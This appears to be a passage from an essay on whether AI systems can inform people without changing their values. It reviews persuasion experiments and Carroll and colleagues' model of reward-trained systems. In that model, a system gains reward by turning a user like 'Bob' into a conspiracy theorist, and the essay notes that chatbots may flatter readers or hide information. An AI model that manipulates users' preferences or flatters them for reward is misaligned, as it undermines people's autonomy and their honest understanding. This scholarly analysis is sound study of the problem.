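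Ammann also argues that preventing legitimate change can be a harm. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she suggests that when people turn a value into an explicit measure, they stop noticing what the measure leaves out, as students who focus on grades may forget about curiosity. An interviewer who wrote down the farmer's weights to preserve them might have the same effect on him.

One respondent to Ammann argued that a person's truly final values are the ones they wouldn't want changed at all. On this view, people's opinions about how to organise society are instrumental and should change over time, in ways governed by deeper values that stay fixed. The respondent conceded that real people aren't coherent enough to have immutable values and often can't tell their means from their ends.

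Bykvist's point about ideals partly supports the reply, since someone with an ideal wants it to hold even in a future where he has abandoned it. Giang is a problem for the reply, because he cares about seriousness for its own sake and still wants to care about it slightly less. A defender could say that Giang has a deeper value, such as balance, which he wouldn't want changed. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard accepts that people sometimes acquire new desires or give up old ones on the basis of their values, but she denies that all progress in valuing is like this. A defender who always finds a deeper value behind the change also faces the same objection as Stigler and Becker.

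### Wei Dai on well-meant influence

The computer engineer Wei Dai thinks that people could lose their values even in a process where everyone is honest and means well. Image-recognition programs often do well on pictures like those they learned from and badly on unfamiliar or slightly altered ones. Dai suspects that human values, similarly, guide people sensibly only within a fairly small range of situations. A well-meaning AI system could take people outside that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking could develop, or by finding options that they couldn't resist. If someone asked it for help with a moral question, it might sincerely offer arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

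Another AI researcher replied that humans, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and so should be able to notice when a case is strange. Dai agrees that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but points out that both can be wrong in the same direction. He sees cults and conspiracy theories as signs that these checks fail even against human persuaders.

It is less clear what it would mean for someone's values to go wrong. A program that labels a cat as a toaster is mistaken because the picture shows a cat, but there may be nothing comparable for a person's values to match. Some researchers therefore prefer to say that society's values will change and that people have preferences about how. Dai objects that this assumes an answer to an open question in ethics. He notes that mathematicians want their beliefs to be true, and don't just have preferences about how those beliefs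 will change. If there are facts about what a person should value, the person can lose something important even if every later self is content. If there are no such facts, "corruption" can only mean a change that some version of the person would reject, and we again have to choose which version to ask.

### Whether a neutral test is possible

Fair process comes closest to avoiding any assumption about which values are better, since people can condemn the cult's methods whatever they think of jazz. Standard decision theory can't supply such an assumption because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

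But the test is not completely neutral. The description of six generations that made the farmer think of his lost son may have exploited his grief, or it may have reminded him of something he had been neglecting. To decide which, we need a view on how much a dead son should count when a man thinks about long lives.

Fairness is also only part of what people mean when they talk about losing values. The farmer's priest might agree that the interviewer never lied, never pressed and left out nothing important, and still believe that the farmer has lost something good. The four tests can't show that he is wrong, because they don't address whether accepting an appointed span is good.

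The interviewer can do his job honestly without settling that argument. Before the first evening, he could ask the farmer which changes in himself he would regard as losses. The farmer could change his mind later, and he might not foresee the change that happens, but the interviewer could report his original answer alongside what he says at the end.

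## What happens when an AI system does the informing

A human interviewer would need 15 hours to cover every pair of features in the farmer's long-lived societies. An AI system could write all the descriptions in minutes, answer questions at any hour and go through the societies again in a different order the next day. But it could also interview a million farmers in the same week, and any slant in its descriptions would reach all of them.

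In most experiments on conversations with AI, researchers told the system to persuade. These experiments show which features of a conversation are associated with people changing their minds, but they can't show what a system would do if asked only to inform.

### Persuading people with facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and about two-fifths of the conversation's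 effect remained a month later.

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. A model told simply to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some strategies from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

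Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate, but what made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when told to use information and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

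This complicates the hope that an AI system could inform the farmer without steering him. A thorough description of a long-lived society contains many checkable claims, and a selection of them can favour one answer even if every claim in it is true.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points and the debaters by 8.3. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better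 than the coached debaters.

That restriction changed the length, speed and content of the replies together, so it doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a related problem. Randomly assigning people to a kind of conversation shows the effect of the assignment, but not of what was said, because participants help shape their own conversations. Someone who keeps asking for evidence will hear more claims, and may also be easier to convince with evidence.

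When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Participants were also poor judges of whether they had been informed. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. This makes it hard to interpret *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), in which people who used a chatbot designed to help voters generally reported understanding the political landscape better. They may well have understood it better, but a test of their knowledge would be better evidence than their own impression.

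Warnings can make AI systems less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short message that the model was biased against the participant's party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a more general warning that people can instruct models to persuade, and that such models may present only one side. But a farmer who discounts everything an AI system tells him will also discount accurate medical evidence. To show that a warning protects people, researchers would have to find that it weakens misleading claims more than sound ones.

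Both sets of persuasion experiments measured opinions about policies, and the second also measured behaviour, but neither measured final values. In the last study of the second set, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so people may have given more because they thought a donation would do more good, without caring any more about children.

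### Values after a conversation

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) did measure values in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, using a revised version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They had 200 American adults read a stranger's dilemma, write advice and answer a third of the questionnaire, then do the same with two more dilemmas. One dilemma concerned a better-paid job in another city when the person's partner would rather stay. In the second round, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

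The researchers told the models to help people reason without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. People who had a conversation still shifted towards personal values, such as achievement and independence, and away from social ones, such as tradition and concern for others. Compared with the readers, they shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, mainly because they gave higher ratings to power and achievement. By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

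A change that fades in minutes is probably not a change in anyone's final values. The conversation may have made ambition more prominent in people's minds for a while, as the attacks of 11 September seem to have done for security. The conversation also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so the experiment can't separate the effect of talking to an AI from that of spending more time on the dilemma.

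The result still matters for the farmer, because an interviewer would naturally ask for his answer as soon as the explanation ended. Even if the shifts in his values faded too quickly to add up over many evenings, he would give every answer before they had faded. Waiting a few days to ask him would be a simple precaution.

The shifts were in nearly the same direction for all three models. If that held more generally, consulting several companies' systems wouldn't cancel out their biases, as it would if the biases were in random directions. But every dilemma in the experiment set personal interests against social ones, and all three models had the same instructions, so the similarity may not extend to other subjects.

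Another experiment found longer-lasting effects. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the ratings the chatbot had tried to lower averaged 7.5 at first, 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings didn't change for acts people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

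People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time anyway, and the chatbot was always pushing in that direction. The neutral comparison doesn't rule out this explanation, because its ratings started near the middle of the scale, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses do. The word "values" in their title is a larger problem. Someone who decides that the manager may have had his reasons has changed his mind about one case, and may still care about fairness as much as before.

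### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An AI system could change people's values without anyone instructing it to, if its training rewards it for pleasing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this. In the usual model of a system trained by reward, each action changes the state of the world and earns a score from a fixed reward function, which represents what the person wants. In their version, the reward function can change as well:

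chance of what comes next = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

score = R_θ(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the system's action and θ is the person's state of mind; s′ and θ′ are the states after the action. In the first line, the action can change the person as well as the world. In the second, the same person can score the same action differently when in a different state of mind.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He doesn't want to see them, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each showing at 100. If the system is rewarded by what Bob thinks at the time, n showings in a row earn:

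−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The table compares this with his original view, assuming that doing nothing scores zero and that the original Bob would have scored every showing at −100.

| Number of showings | Total by Bob's view at the time | Total by his original view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

From the third showing onwards, changing Bob earns more reward than leaving him alone. Training a system to maximise its total reward over at least three steps is enough to make it change him, even if it has no goal of promoting conspiracies. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and no way back to the first. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could, then over a long enough period changing them is the best strategy, because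 the initial loss of reward happens only once. They think systems that recommend videos or posts and learn from clicks are in roughly this position.

The scores alone don't show whether the system wrongs Bob, though it seems obvious that it does. The same scores could describe Callard's music student, who is bored by her first symphony and loves the later ones. Carroll and colleagues themselves point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable.

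The natural remedy is to score everything by Bob's initial view. If he dislikes conspiracy theories at first, the best policy is never to show him any. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns what he wants, the best policy is to keep showing them to him. If he later lost interest, the system would score higher by winning him back. Asking him again every year might not help, because a man who sees conspiracy theories every day will probably say he likes them.

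This remedy doesn't even guarantee that the system will leave people as they are. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. A system that scores by his initial view would push him into writing poetry and keep him writing it, even though becoming a poet would make him hate being one.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system, which differ mainly in whose view counts.

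| Whose view decides the score | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Any change pays if it leaves the person approving |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in the initial view, or still change the person, as with Derek |
| The views they would have had without the system | It gives up on improving those views, and can still change the person |
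| The person's at each moment, provided their views develop as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| One view picked out as correct, as in coherent extrapolated volition | Someone has to pick it, and it can still lead to changes like Derek's |
| Every view the person could come to have, none of which may prefer that the system had done nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

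The paper concludes that every objective either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. The second row may describe how companies already train chatbots. People compare answers after reading them, so a system can do well by flattering its readers or hiding information from them.

The last row is the paper's own proposal, which is attractive because nobody has to say which of a person's selves is right. But it gives every possible self a veto. If some sequence of conversations could turn the farmer into a man who thinks it sinful even to discuss longer lives, that man would prefer that the interviews had never happened, so the system must not hold them. A fanatical future self could also dominate Pettigrew's weighted average if he cared intensely enough, but under this proposal he only has to be possible to block the interviews.

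The rule in the fifth row, that a person's views must develop as they would have without the system, has a different problem. In this model, a person's state of mind includes beliefs as well as preferences, so the rule forbids teaching him anything that would change his evaluations. If the farmer changes his answer because he learns that people would stay healthy, he counts as influenced, just as Bob does. A rule meant to protect people from steering would therefore have to treat beliefs and final values separately.

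### Limits on how far people may change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) offer a way to make that separation by dividing preferences into four layers: immediate wants, instrumental goals, identity and abstract values. They think people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an AI system can't avoid influencing those preferences. They therefore treat the problem as one of control in the engineering sense, which means keeping a changing quantity on an acceptable path. People's values may develop, but the development should be coherent, well informed, approved by the person on reflection and "bounded against manipulation".

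One kind of bound would limit how much or how quickly a person's values could change. If beliefs and values were in separate layers, the limit would apply only to the weight the farmer gives to family and to his appointed span of life, and he could still change his mind about medicine as fast as the evidence justified.

Limiting how fast a value can change is not enough by itself. If the weight on family could rise by at most a quarter each evening, the farmer's rises of a fifth would all be allowed, and the weight would still go from 5 to about 31 in ten evenings. A rule that the weight must never more than double would stop the interviews on the fourth evening, when the weight reached 10.4.

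But the limit on doubling needs a baseline. Suppose the birth of a great-grandchild would have raised the weight from 5 to 12 without any interviews. If the limit is measured from where he started, he has exceeded it before the system does anything, and a system that tried to bring him back under 10 would be interfering with an ordinary change of heart. If it is measured from his most recent answer, each answer becomes a new starting point, so there is no limit on the total change. The most sensible baseline is what his weight would have been without the system, which is the baseline Carroll and colleagues use to define influence, and it would put the limit at 24.

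Nobody can observe that baseline, because the same man can't both have the interviews and not have them. Researchers could withhold the interviews from a random group of his neighbours and see how their values changed, but this would show the system's average effect, not its effect on him. Even that would become difficult once most of the neighbours were talking to AI systems about other things. The baseline also isn't neutral, because without the interviews the farmer might have learned about long lives from his priest or from the company selling the injections. Measuring change from that baseline treats their influence as acceptable. And if he began with a range from 3 to 12 rather than a settled weight, there is no single starting point to double.

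Measurement error makes it harder still to enforce a limit for one person. In a preliminary test by Rahman and colleagues, a third of the values questionnaire had an average reliability of about 0.76, where 1 would mean no error. With that reliability, the difference between two sets of answers has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.24), or about 0.7 of the spread between people, even if nobody's values have changed. About a third of people would appear to have moved by more than that in either direction. The shift that conversations with AI produced was smaller, at 0.37 to 0.51. Fifty people in each group were enough to detect the average shift, but the farmer's answers alone wouldn't show whether the system had changed his values.
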